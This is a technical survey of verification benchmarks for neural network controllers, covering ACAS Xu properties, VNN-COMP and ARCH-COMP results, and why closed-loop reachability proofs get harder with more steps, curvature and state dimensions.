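# Verification benchmarks for neural network controllers: choosing properties between the trivial and the infeasible

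## What a verification benchmark for a learned controller contains

A verification benchmark for a learned controller is a collection of tasks, each pairing a trained neural network with an exact claim about its behaviour. A program called a verifier must either prove the claim for every input in a continuous range or find an input that violates it. Testing cannot prove the claim, because it only samples the range.

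Researchers use these benchmarks to compare verifiers. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), held every year since 2020, covers networks on their own. ARCH-COMP, another yearly competition, has a category for networks that control a simulated physical system. Both need tasks of moderate difficulty, because a claim that every verifier proves, or that none does, cannot be used to rank them. Engineers care about whether the whole machine stays safe for its whole mission, but this is often too hard for any verifier to prove. Benchmark designers therefore look for intermediate properties, which are harder than what simple methods can prove but easier than the full safety property.

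### A controller in its loop

In control engineering, the controller maps a measured state to an action, and the plant is the physical system that the action moves, described by equations of motion. A learned controller is a neural network that does this mapping. The network picks an action, the plant moves, sensors measure the new state, and the network picks again. Everett (2021), in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, identifies this loop as the main difficulty. The network's output influences its own next input, so any looseness in an estimate of the output compounds over time.

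The oldest and best-known example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that tells an unmanned aircraft (the "ownship") whether to turn away from another aircraft (the "intruder"). Its designers first computed the best advice for each situation and stored it in a lookup table, but the table took over 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified avionics hardware. An array of 45 small neural networks, which takes less than 3 megabytes, replaced the table. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) described these networks and made them a test case for verification.

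The number 45 comes from two measurements that the designers split into fixed values: the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values between 0 and 100 seconds). Each combination has its own network. The other five measurements are that network's inputs:

- ρ, the distance to the intruder
- θ, the angle to the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading
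- ψ, the intruder's heading, relative to the ownship's
- v_own and v_int, the two speeds

Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six hidden layers. A ReLU neuron passes a positive value through unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. The five outputs are scores for five advisories: clear of conflict (no turn needed), weak left and weak right (1.5 degrees per second), and strong left and strong right (3 degrees per second). The controller selects the advisory with the lowest score.

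To put ACAS Xu in a loop one has to add a plant. Sheikhi and Bak (2023), in *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, use a simple one in which an aircraft at position (x, y) flies at constant speed v with heading ω and turns at the commanded rate u:

ẋ = v cos ω,  ẏ = v sin ω,  ω̇ = u

The network runs once per second, and the aircraft holds the command until the next run. Each advisory also helps select which of the 45 networks runs next, so the loop switches controllers.

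### Ten claims about a single evaluation

Most work on ACAS Xu leaves the plant out. It concerns open-loop properties, which are claims about one evaluation of the network: inputs in this set give outputs in that set. Property 3 is typical. In words, if the intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the ownship, the network does not advise clear of conflict (COC). As a formula, for every input x = (ρ, θ, ψ, v_own, v_int):

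if 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960,
then N(x)ᵢ < N(x)_COC for at least one other advisory i.

N(x)ᵢ is the score that the network N gives to advisory i. Distances are in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second. A ψ close to π means that the intruder's nose points back at the ownship. Where no upper limit is given, it is the top of the input range.

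The full list, with the outcomes that Katz and colleagues obtained from their verifier Reluplex in 2017, looks like this:

| Property | Claim | Networks | Outcome in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower: the COC score is at most 1500 | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out |
| 2 | Same situation: COC does not have the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated |
| 3 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching: no COC | 42 | all proved |
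| 4 | Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly than the ownship flies: no COC | 42 | all proved |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | proved |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away: COC | 1 | proved |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timed out |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advisory weak left: COC or weak left | 1 | violated |
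| 9 | Intruder nearby, previous advisory weak right: strong left | 1 | proved |
| 10 | Intruder far away: COC | 1 | proved |

Properties 1 and 2 cover exactly the same inputs, but the first held on at least 41 of 45 networks and the second failed on 35 of 36. The choice of output condition alone made the difference. The 35 failures reflected the networks' strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory. This behaviour turned out to be acceptable, so the property was too strict. The counterexample to property 8, however, confirmed a disagreement between the network and the original lookup table that had also appeared in simulation, and the remedy was to retrain the network.

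### Instances, counterexamples and outcomes

In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) define an instance as one network, one property and one time limit, and a benchmark as a set of related instances. VNN-COMP runs properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and properties 5 to 10 on one network each, which makes 4 × 45 + 6 = 186 instances. Each instance gets 116 seconds so that all of them fit into six hours. The network comes as a file in ONNX, an exchange format for trained neural networks, and the property as a separate file in VNN-LIB, a query language for constraints on a network's inputs and outputs.

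Every open-loop property has the same logical shape. A precondition Pre picks out the inputs of interest, a postcondition Post picks out the acceptable outputs, and the property is

for all x: Pre(x) ⇒ Post(N(x)).

Verifiers work on the negation of this, the question whether

there exists an x with Pre(x) and not Post(N(x)).

An x of that kind is a counterexample. The two questions have opposite answers, so answering one answers the other. The negated question has the advantage that a single counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, while nobody can go through a continuum of inputs one at a time. It also suits existing constraint solvers, the product of decades of work, which look for values that satisfy a list of constraints or show that there are none. Property 3 is particularly convenient to negate. "Some other advisory scores lower than COC" becomes "COC scores no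 higher than any of the other four", which is four linear inequalities that must hold together. Property 5, "Strong right has the lowest score", fails if any one of the other four advisories scores lower, so the verifier has to rule out four separate cases.

The switch makes benchmarks harder to read. Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*, follow the solver community's convention of calling an instance SAT if a counterexample exists and UNSAT if none does, so UNSAT means the property holds. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, complain that people who write VNN-LIB files have to negate the property by hand. A mistake in the negation can produce a valid file that specifies a different property.

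An instance is proved if the verifier shows that no counterexample exists, violated if it finds one, and unresolved if it runs out of time or stops without an answer. Attack programs that follow the network's gradients towards bad outputs are fast and often find counterexamples. When such a search fails, the instance is still unresolved because, as Brix and colleagues stress, the failure does not imply that the property holds.

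A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every instance of the kind it accepts. Katz and colleagues prove that the Reluplex procedure is both, but their program used floating-point arithmetic for speed, and rounding errors mean that the proof does not fully apply to the code. Completeness also does not limit how long the verifier may take. The problem is NP-complete, so the worst-case running time is likely to grow very rapidly with the size of the network, and Reluplex timed out on property 7.

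Faster methods give up completeness. Bound propagation computes guaranteed lower and upper bounds on each neuron's value, layer by layer, and proves the property if the output bounds are tight enough. Otherwise the result is inconclusive. Branch and bound resolves such results by splitting the problem into cases and bounding each one separately, until every case is proved or one yields a counterexample.

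### Claims about the loop

A closed-loop property is a claim about controller and plant running together over time. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, give a definition that covers most of the benchmarks in this area. Time advances in steps of length δ, and the state changes by

x_{t+1} = x_t + (F(x_t) + B·u(x_t) + ε)·δ,

where F describes how the plant moves by itself, u is the neural network, the matrix B describes how its actions enter, and ε is any disturbance from a given set. The designer of the benchmark then fixes a set I of starting states, a horizon of T steps, a goal set G and, for each step t, a set A(t) of unsafe states. A reach-avoid property has two halves:

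- reach: for every starting state in I there is a step t ≤ T at which the system is in G, whatever the disturbances;
- avoid: at no step t ≤ T can the system, from any starting state in I, be in A(t).

A benchmark may require only that the controller reach a goal or only that it avoid unsafe states. In closed-loop ACAS Xu, for example, the aircraft must stay at least 500 feet apart horizontally once they have lost vertical separation.

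For property 3, somebody wrote the input box by hand, and the verifier has to consider only one pass through one network. In a closed loop, only the starting states are given. The network's inputs at step 40 depend on its previous 39 actions and the plant's motion, so the verifier has to work out what they can be. It does this by computing reachable sets. The reachable set at step t contains every state the system can be in at that step. Exact reachable sets are usually too complicated to compute, so verifiers use an over-approximation, a simpler set that contains the true one. If the over-approximation doesn't overlap A(t), the true set doesn't either. An overlap is inconclusive, because it may consist entirely of states that the real system never visits. Showing a violation also takes a whole trajectory, and each action along it may look reasonable on its own.

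### Trivial and infeasible

One way to test whether a benchmark instance is trivial is to see if a deliberately simple verifier can settle it. VNN-COMP 2026 had an entrant built for this purpose, called SuperSimple, which runs a standard gradient attack to look for a counterexample and then tries bound propagation, without any splitting. On the ACAS Xu benchmark it settled 92 of the 186 instances, 54 by proof and 38 by counterexample. About half of the benchmark is therefore trivial in this sense, and only the other half can separate a sophisticated verifier from a simple one. The organisers used a narrower version of this test in 2021, when a violated instance earned 1 point if a simple attack could find its counterexample, while other instances earned 10. Both tests depend on a baseline and a time limit, so the same instance can become trivial if either changes.

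"Infeasible" is the more slippery word, because people use it for situations that have little in common.

The property may be false, as with property 8, in which case no verifier can prove it. This doesn't make the instance a bad one, since a counterexample settles it. It becomes a problem when the designer wanted a proof, or when counterexamples are so rare that nobody finds them and the property looks hard rather than false.

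A property may also be true but too hard for current verifiers to prove within the time limit. Whether it is too hard depends more on the year and the machine than on the property. In 2017, Reluplex needed on average over two and a half hours per network for its 41 proofs of property 1 and timed out on the remaining four networks. In 2026, three verifiers settled all 186 instances in under two minutes each. A timeout looks the same whether the property is true or false, so a designer who calls an unresolved property "true but too hard" is guessing unless an independent argument shows that it is true.

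The remaining possibility is that the property cannot be written in the format that verifiers read. According to *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), version 1.0 of VNN-LIB assumed one network with one input and one output, so there was no direct way to compare two networks or two runs of the same network. That excluded, for example, the claim that any two nearly identical situations, anywhere in the input space, get nearly identical scores. Plants were also difficult to represent. Benchmark designers worked around such limits by building the missing pieces into the network. One VNN-COMP benchmark tests whether the output of a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images stays close to a linear function of its input. A condition on outputs alone cannot express this, so the proposers added a connection that copies the inputs to the output side. This works, but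 the network being verified is then no longer the one that runs on the machine, an objection Roy and colleagues raise to the related trick of merging several networks into one. Version 2.0 allows several networks, several inputs and outputs, and conditions on hidden layers, and VNN-COMP 2026 already had two variants of the ACAS Xu benchmark that exist only in the new format.

It helps to identify which of these problems applies before changing the property. If the property is false, the controller needs to be replaced or the requirement reconsidered. If the property cannot be expressed, it needs a new encoding. An intermediate property is the natural remedy only when the verifiers cannot handle the original one.

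### How an intermediate property relates to the full one

Let P be the full property and P′ the intermediate one. The value of a result about P′ depends on the logical relation between P and P′, which has four cases.

| Relation | If P′ is proved | If P′ is violated | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| P implies P′ | P stays open | P is false | P: a drone stays clear of a wall for 50 steps. P′: it stays clear for the first 5. |
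| P′ implies P | P is true | P stays open | P: a car that starts in the middle third of its lane is never outside the lane. P′: every step from the middle third ends in the middle third. |
| P′₁, …, P′ₖ together equal P | P is true once all k are proved | P is false as soon as one is violated | P: a controller keeps a pendulum upright from every starting angle in a range. P′ᵢ: it does so from the i-th slice of the range. |
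| No logical link | P stays open | P stays open | P: two aircraft never collide. P′: the network does not advise COC when the intruder is dead ahead. |

The weaker kind of property, in the first row, is the easiest to make. Shrinking the set of inputs or enlarging the set of acceptable outputs weakens an open-loop property, and a closed-loop property can also be weakened by shortening the horizon. Such properties are useful for ranking verifiers and catching bad controllers early, but proving one does not establish safety.

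With a stronger P′, the risk is that P′ is false even though P is true. The car in the table, for example, might sometimes drift out of the middle third but always come back. The stronger claim can still be worth trying to prove because it can have a simpler form, and here P′ concerns one step rather than all of them. The VNN-COMP benchmark cersyve takes this approach. Its networks combine a controller, a model of the plant and a learned safety certificate, which is a function of the state whose local conditions imply long-run safety. The verifier checks two such conditions over a bounded region of states. The first is that the states the certificate marks as safe respect the constraints, and the second is that the system never leaves those states. A counterexample shows that the certificate is invalid, but the controller may still be safe.

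Splitting, in the third row, is the only one of the four that keeps the property equivalent to the original. Property 6 of ACAS Xu is already split this way. It covers intruders at angles from 0.7 to π on one side and from −π to −0.7 on the other, and a verifier can treat the two ranges as separate tasks. Branch and bound makes such splits automatically. Both halves of a reach-avoid property can be split by starting state, and the avoid half can also be split by time step because it has to hold at every step. The reach half can't be split by time step because it only requires that the goal be reached at some step, which can differ from one starting state to the next.

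The ten ACAS Xu properties are proxies if the full property is that the aircraft do not collide. A network can satisfy property 3 and still turn the wrong way, because the property only rules out the advice to do nothing. It can also violate property 3 at some state and correct itself a second later, with ample room left to avoid a collision. Sheikhi and Bak make the first of these points when they argue that open-loop proofs do not guarantee that the system works correctly. Satisfying a proxy may still be good evidence of safety, but engineers have to judge how strong that evidence is, because the proof does not establish it.

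## Why a full safety property can be out of reach

A controller may satisfy its full safety property, from every intended starting state and for the whole mission, even though no verifier can prove it. A verifier over-approximates the set of states the system can actually reach, and the proof succeeds only if this larger set avoids the unsafe region. Approximating the network and the plant both add error, which can grow quickly over many steps of the closed loop.

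### Loose bounds on one evaluation

The function

f(x) = x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

is a very small network, with two ReLU neurons and a direct connection from input to output. It is zero everywhere. For positive x the first two terms cancel, and for negative x the first and the last do.

Suppose a verifier has to bound f for all x in [−1, 1]. The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which replaces every term by its range. Here x lies between −1 and 1, and both ReLU terms lie between 0 and 1, so

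f(x) ∈ [−1, 1] − [0, 1] + [0, 1] = [−2, 2].

This bound is correct but very loose. To reach −2, x would have to be −1 in the first term and 1 in the other two. Interval arithmetic allows that because it treats the x in each term as a separate variable.

Splitting the input range tightens the bound. On a piece of width w, the same calculation gives [−w, w], wherever the piece lies. Cutting [−1, 1] into N equal pieces makes each one 2/N wide, so proving |f| ≤ ε takes 2/ε pieces.

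| Claim | Equal pieces needed |
|---|---|
| \|f\| ≤ 1 | 2 |
| \|f\| ≤ 0.1 | 20 |
| \|f\| ≤ 0.01 | 200 |
| f = 0 | no finite number is enough |

All four claims are true of the same function on the same inputs. They differ only in their margin, which is the distance between the true value and the limit. The smaller the margin, the more computation the proof takes.

A method that tracks linear relations between the terms does much better. If it splits the range at 0, then ReLU(x) = x and ReLU(−x) = 0 on the right half, so f = x − x = 0 exactly. The left half works the same way, so two pieces are enough to prove the strongest claim. Without a split, the method can bound each ReLU term between straight lines. Over [−1, 1], ReLU(x) lies between x/2 and (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) lies between −x/2 and (1 − x)/2. Combining these bounds shows that f lies between −0.5 and 0.5, a range four times tighter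 than interval arithmetic gives. Modern bound propagation uses lines like these and adjusts their slopes numerically to tighten the result.

How much splitting the input set tightens the bounds also depends on the method. *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023) compares bounds by how fast their overestimate shrinks as the input set gets smaller. Halving the width of the inputs roughly halves the overestimate for interval arithmetic and roughly quarters it for bounds that use the function's derivatives.

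### The number of cases

One split was enough for f because both of its neurons switch at x = 0. In a larger network, the neurons switch in different places. A neuron is unstable over a set of inputs if some of those inputs turn it on and others turn it off. Once a verifier fixes every unstable neuron as on or off, the network is linear and the remaining problem is easy. But k unstable neurons allow up to 2^k on-off patterns, or about a million for 20 neurons. If all 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network were unstable, there would be up to about 2 × 10^90 patterns.

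In practice, branch and bound visits only a small fraction of these patterns, because a good bound can settle many at once. But Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete in general, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly.

A few ReLUs are enough to see why. For an input x between 0 and 1, the sum ReLU(x − ½) + ReLU(½ − x) reaches ½ only if x is exactly 0 or exactly 1. A condition on the output can therefore force an input to act as a yes-or-no variable. For such variables, 1 − a means "not a", and

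1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

is 1 if at least one of a, b and c is 1, and 0 otherwise, so it means "a or b or c". Networks built from these parts can express any list of logical conditions. A verifier that always found counterexamples quickly could then quickly solve every logic puzzle of this form, including the standard hard ones.

NP-completeness also means that a counterexample is quick to check, but a proof that none exists may have to cover an enormous number of cases, and nobody knows a general way to make it short. This makes safety properties hard to verify, because showing that one holds requires such a proof.

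A verifier can also split the input box instead of the neurons. If it divides each of d inputs into m pieces, it gets m^d boxes. Ten pieces per input produce 100,000 boxes for an ACAS Xu network, which has five inputs, and a trillion for a system with twelve states.

### Errors that build up over time

In a closed loop, a verifier has to use each over-approximation as the input to the next step. A system with a single state is enough to show the damage. Let

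x(t+1) = x(t) + δu(t), with u(t) = −k·x(t) and kδ = 0.1.

The controller pushes the state x towards zero, and every step multiplies x by 0.9. If the starting states fill the interval [−1, 1], the true reachable set after 40 steps is about [−0.015, 0.015].

Now suppose the verifier bounds the controller and the plant separately. When x lies in [−r, r], the term δu lies in [−0.1r, 0.1r], and adding the two ranges gives [−1.1r, 1.1r]. The computed set grows by a factor of 1.1 in each step, although the real one shrinks, and after 40 steps it is 45 times as wide as at the start. The real system never leaves [−1, 1], but the proof of the safety property |x| ≤ 2 fails at the eighth step.

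The calculation goes wrong because it allows x = r and u = +kr together, as if the controller pushed the state away from zero. More generally, according to Jafarpour and colleagues, an analysis that lets the plant receive any value in the network's output range treats the controller as an adversary and loses the benefit of its corrections.

Splitting the starting set postpones the failure but can require many pieces. The centre of each piece now moves towards zero, as it should, but its width still grows by a factor of 1.1 per step. Proving |x| ≤ 2 for 40 steps takes 23 equal pieces, and proving it for 80 steps takes 1,025. With six state variables, 23 pieces along each make 148 million boxes.

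Keeping the link between x and u removes the problem. The verifier substitutes u = −kx before it computes any range and gets x(t+1) = 0.9·x(t), which is exact. A real network is not linear, so some error remains, but it can be harmless. If the linear bounds on the network misplace the next state by at most e, the half-width of the computed set follows

r(t+1) = 0.9·r(t) + e,

and it settles at 10e however long the system runs. The catch is that e depends on r. Linear bounds on a network get looser as the set of inputs gets wider, which makes the next set wider still. Below some size the controller's corrections win and the computed sets shrink. Above it they can blow up within a few steps, so the same verifier may handle a small starting set with ease and get nowhere with a larger one.

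### Rotation, curvature and dimension

With two or more state variables, enclosing the reachable set in boxes adds another error, even if the plant is linear. Suppose the starting states form an upright square centred on the origin, and the plant rotates it by 45 degrees per step. After eight steps the true set is back where it started. A verifier that draws an upright box around the set after each step makes the sides √2 times longer every time, so after eight steps they are 16 times too long. Smaller turns do not help. With 360 turns of one degree, the sides end up about 480 times too long.

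*POLAR-Express* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) calls this the wrapping effect. The paper's remedy is to keep the transformations in symbolic form, multiply them together and draw a box only at the end. Eight 45-degree turns combine into a full turn, which leaves the square unchanged, so the error vanishes. The remedy works fully only for linear transformations.

Most plants in the benchmarks are nonlinear. The equations of a quadrotor, for example, multiply its speeds by sines and cosines of its angles, so a box of states turns into a curved set that straight-sided shapes fit badly. For a smooth function, the gap between the curve and its best straight-line bounds grows roughly with the square of the set's width, so a starting set ten times wider can produce a hundred times the error in a single step.

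If the plant is linear, the controller is a ReLU network and time advances in a fixed number of discrete steps, the whole run is one long ReLU network, and a complete verifier would eventually prove or disprove the safety property. But exact reachability for general nonlinear systems is undecidable, as Wang and colleagues note, so no algorithm can correctly determine which states are reachable for every such system.

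Each remedy takes more computation as the number of state variables grows. Each dimension a verifier splits multiplies the number of boxes. Polynomials can follow curved sets, but they need more terms in higher dimensions. A general cubic polynomial has 10 terms in two variables and 455 in twelve, and the verifier needs one polynomial for every state variable.

### What the tools keep and what they drop

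Tools for closed-loop verification differ mainly in how much of the dependence between states, actions and earlier states they carry from step to step.

A Taylor model is a polynomial p together with an interval I, such that the true value always lies in p(x) + I. If x is the starting state, p describes how each later state depends on x, and I contains the approximation errors. POLAR-Express pushes Taylor models through the network layer by layer and then through the plant. This is precise, but the polynomials take a lot of computation in high dimensions, and wrapping can still widen the interval.

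CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, uses polynomial zonotopes for both the network and the plant. An ordinary zonotope is a centre point plus a sum of fixed vectors, each scaled by a number between −1 and 1. Rotating a zonotope gives another zonotope, so the result doesn't need to be enclosed in a box. Polynomial zonotopes also allow products of the scaling numbers, so they can be curved.

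Other tools analyse the network and the plant separately, each with a method suited to it. This risks the same problem that produced the 1.1 in the one-state example. Wang and colleagues tested the simplest version of this approach by joining α,β-CROWN, a leading open-loop verifier, to Flow*, an established tool for analysing plants. On 30 closed-loop problems, the combination proved no properties and refuted two. POLAR-Express settled all 30, including a quadrotor with twelve states, which took nearly nine minutes. On that quadrotor, the combination completed three control steps, and Verisig 2.0, which also uses Taylor models, failed within the first step after almost five hours. Wang and colleagues developed POLAR-Express and chose the settings for the other tools, so the exact ranking is somewhat uncertain, but no plausible change of settings would explain why the combination proved no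 properties.

The developers of α,β-CROWN have since built CROWN-Reach, which still analyses the network by bound propagation but passes linear relations, rather than just ranges, to the Taylor models of the plant. The tool immrax, from the Georgia Institute of Technology, is designed more for speed. In its basic form, it tracks only the lower and upper limits of each state, so it can analyse a system with n states by computing a single trajectory of a system with 2n states. Jafarpour and colleagues ran an earlier implementation of this idea on a platoon of vehicles with up to 200 state variables, far more than polynomial methods usually handle.

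Mixed-integer encodings instead turn the run into one large optimisation problem. A 0-1 variable records whether a ReLU is on or off, and further 0-1 variables select a piece of the piecewise-linear bounds around each nonlinear term of the plant. A general-purpose solver then searches for the worst case. OVERTVerify and OvertPoly work this way and preserve relations across many steps. However, the number of 0-1 variables grows with the network and the horizon, and neither tool accepts smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid.

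Some tools give a weaker guarantee instead. *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2024) describes GoTube, which encloses the trajectories by solving optimisation problems and avoids the wrapping effect. Its enclosure is correct only with a chosen statistical confidence, so its results are not proofs in the same sense as the other tools' results.

### Branch and bound over the whole run

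CLIPPER, which Akinwande and colleagues introduced in September 2026, brings the methods of open-loop verifiers to the unrolled loop. It chains one copy of the network and the plant per time step into a single graph and places linear bounds around every nonlinear part. It then proceeds as follows:

1. It computes a box of reachable states for each step from the box before. Within a step it bounds network and plant jointly, so it would find the factor 0.9 in the one-state example, but it drops all relations between one step and the next.
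2. If a box overlaps the unsafe set or misses the goal, it recomputes that box with linear bounds that run all the way back to the starting state.
3. If this is still too loose, it turns to branch and bound. It can split a neuron into on and off, or split the range of a state at any step, including steps in the middle of the run.

Open-loop verification has no equivalent to splitting a set partway through a run. With the same number of subproblems, these splits produced final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller in volume than splitting only the starting set, but took 15 to 25 per cent longer.

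CLIPPER never split a neuron on any of the ARCH-COMP benchmarks. The benchmarks' controllers are small, and most of the looseness came from the bounds on the plant. In the Unicycle benchmark, only 7 of the controller's 500 neurons were unstable in the first pass. NP-completeness is an obstacle for networks in general, but the plant and the number of steps matter more for these systems.

### The ARCH-COMP suite in continuous time

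The AINNCS (artificial intelligence and neural network control systems) category of ARCH-COMP has used the same 12 benchmarks since 2024. In its main version, the plant moves continuously, while the controller reads the state at fixed intervals and holds its action in between. Four tools took part in 2026, and three of them analysed this version. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the following results for those three. Numbers are proof times in seconds.

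| Benchmark and requirement | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACC: a car keeps a safe gap for 5 s after the car ahead brakes | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| TORA, ReLU controller: a cart on a spring stays within limits for 20 s | 9.0 | 2.9 | 65.6 |
| TORA, tanh controller: the cart reaches a target within 5 s | 2.4 | 5.9 | 0.1 |
| TORA, sigmoid controller: same target | 4.7 | 7.1 | 0.1 |
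| Unicycle: a car reaches a small target within 10 s | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| Single pendulum: the angle stays in a range from 0.5 s to 1 s | 4.1 | 0.6 | 4.1 |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller: within limits for 1 s | unresolved | 67.3 | 824.7 |
| Double pendulum, "more robust" controller: tighter limits for 0.4 s | violated | violated | violated |
| Airplane: sideways position and angles within limits for 2 s | violated | violated | violated |
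| Attitude control: a rotating body avoids an unsafe region for 3 s | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| Quadrotor: reaches and holds an altitude, 5 s horizon | 33.4 | 3,465.8 | unresolved |
| Navigation, standard controller: avoids an obstacle, reaches a goal at 6 s | 411.6 | 134.9 | unresolved |
| Navigation, robust controller: same task | 2.3 | 22.5 | 7.6 |

Most of these can now be proved by at least one tool, but some of the proofs depend on splitting the starting set into many smaller boxes. CROWN-Reach used 1,024 boxes for the quadrotor. JuliaReach could not handle the full starting set, in which six states range from −0.4 to 0.4, and succeeded only when each ranged from −0.004 to 0.004. Each of the six ranges is then one hundredth as wide, so the set has one trillionth of the volume.

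The navigation benchmark shows that a property can be out of reach for one controller and easy for another that does the same job. Its two controllers have the same size, plant, starting set and goal, but the developers trained the robust one on whole sets of states and not just on single points. CROWN-Reach needed 640 boxes for the standard controller and 25 for the robust one, and CORA was about 180 times faster on the robust one.

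Most tools failed to verify CartPole, in which a controller balances a pole on a moving cart. The controller acts every 0.02 seconds and the requirement runs to 10 seconds, so there are 500 control steps, compared with 50 for the quadrotor. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that this high frequency adds to the over-approximation. CORA's proof covers only a smaller starting set, which has 40 per cent of the intended width in each of four dimensions and therefore less than 3 per cent of the intended volume. Spacecraft docking stayed unresolved for another year.

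The full safety property for VerticalCAS, a vertical relative of ACAS Xu, is hard to verify because it must hold for every choice the pilot could make. The aircraft must stay out of a near-collision zone for ten steps, and with up to three accelerations to choose from at each step, there can be 59,049 sequences. The organisers let tools assume a fixed rule instead, such as always choosing the acceleration that brings the aircraft closest to the intruder. Under this rule, CORA and CROWN-Reach found violations for three of the four initial descent rates and proved safety for the slowest. The violations also disprove the full property for those three rates, since the pilot could make the same choices. The proof for the slowest rate covers only the fixed rule, because the acceleration that brings the aircraft closest at one step may not be the most dangerous over all ten.

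The fourth tool, immrax, assumed that the controller reacts continuously, without holding its action between readings. It therefore analysed a different system, and its results can differ from those of the other tools. The other three tools proved the single pendulum safe, but under continuous feedback it violates its requirement. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025) had already reported disagreements for this reason in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* on two benchmarks, the single pendulum and attitude control. For attitude control, the 2026 report gives immrax's result as "falsified" in the results table but "verified" in the text, so that result is best left aside.

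In 2026 the returning tools settled essentially nothing they had not settled in 2025, and only JuliaReach became notably faster. It cut its time for the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14 and for TORA with the ReLU controller from 232 seconds to 66. The one-state example suggests why such gains may not let a tool verify many more steps. If a verifier can handle three times as many pieces, it gains 11 or 12 steps when it has one state to split, but only about two when it has six states to split equally finely.

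### The same suite in discrete time

Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on a discrete-time version of the suite. This version replaces the plant's continuous motion with steps computed by the forward Euler rule, which adds the current rate of change times the step length to the current state. They compared six tools on 12 instances from the 2025 edition, running each tool on the same discrete system and, as far as possible, with its own competition settings.

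They also ran simulations from sampled starting states, which indicated that four of the 12 specifications are false. For those four, marked F below, the number is the time a tool took to compute the reachable sets, not the time for a proof. A cross means the tool's result was inconclusive, and a dash means the tool does not support the instance.

| Instance | States | Steps | CLIPPER | CORA | immrax | CROWN-Reach | OvertPoly | OVERTVerify |
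|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACC | 6 | 50 | 0.5 | 60.4 | 10.0 | × | 12.0 | 111.0 |
| TORA 1 | 4 | 20 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 6.1 | × | 562.0 | 984.0 |
| TORA 2 (F) | 4 | 10 | 0.3 | 17.3 | 12.7 | 0.8 | – | – |
| TORA 3 (F) | 4 | 10 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 8.1 | 0.7 | – | – |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 79.1 | 13.3 | × | × | 3,941.0 | 16,348.0 |
| Single pendulum (F) | 2 | 20 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 3.8 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
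| Airplane (F) | 12 | 20 | 14.6 | × | 61.1 | × | – | – |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 | × | 20.0 | 2.4 | – | – |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | × | × | × | × | – | – |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | × | × | × | × | – | – |
| Navigation 1 (standard) | 4 | 30 | 865.1 | 265.1 | × | × | – | – |
| Navigation 2 (robust) | 4 | 30 | 105.5 | 7.4 | × | × | – | – |

CLIPPER resolved 10 of the 12 instances, more than any other tool. It proved six of the eight specifications that sampling did not falsify. CORA came next with eight instances, five of them proofs. No tool resolved the quadrotor or spacecraft docking instances.

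These results fit the sources of error described above. CORA was faster on Unicycle and the navigation instances, where the vehicle turns and its set of states rotates. CLIPPER stores that set as an upright box, and Akinwande and colleagues think the resulting wrapping is probably why it had to refine more. On attitude control and the airplane, which have six and twelve states, CLIPPER reached conclusive results with boxes, while CORA did not with its richer shapes. The two mixed-integer tools could prove Unicycle, but one took more than an hour and the other took four and a half hours. CROWN-Reach is harder to judge because it has no discrete-time mode, and Akinwande and colleagues had to change its source code to include it.

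The times and verdicts in this table cannot be compared with the 2026 competition results, because the computers differed and the discrete systems behave differently from the continuous ones. TORA 2 and 3 are true in continuous time but false here. A cart on a frictionless spring should swing equally far each time, but each half-second Euler step widens the swing by about 12 per cent. After ten steps the swing is roughly three times too wide, and the cart misses a target that it reaches in continuous time.

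The same arithmetic casts doubt on one of the six proofs. The paper's appendix gives TORA 1 a step of 1 second. With Euler steps of that length, the cart's position after three steps is 2x₂ − 2x₁ plus at most 0.3, where x₁ is its starting position (at least 0.6) and x₂ its starting velocity (at most −0.6). The position is therefore at most −2.1 whatever the controller does, which is below the property's lower limit of −2. Five tools nevertheless report a proof. The experiments may have used a shorter step than the appendix states, but if they did not, all five proofs are wrong.

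The difference is reversed for the quadrotor. CORA and CROWN-Reach proved the continuous-time version in 2026, but every tool that supports the discrete-time version failed on it. The discrete-time version may be harder to bound, or it may be false, with counterexamples that sampling missed.

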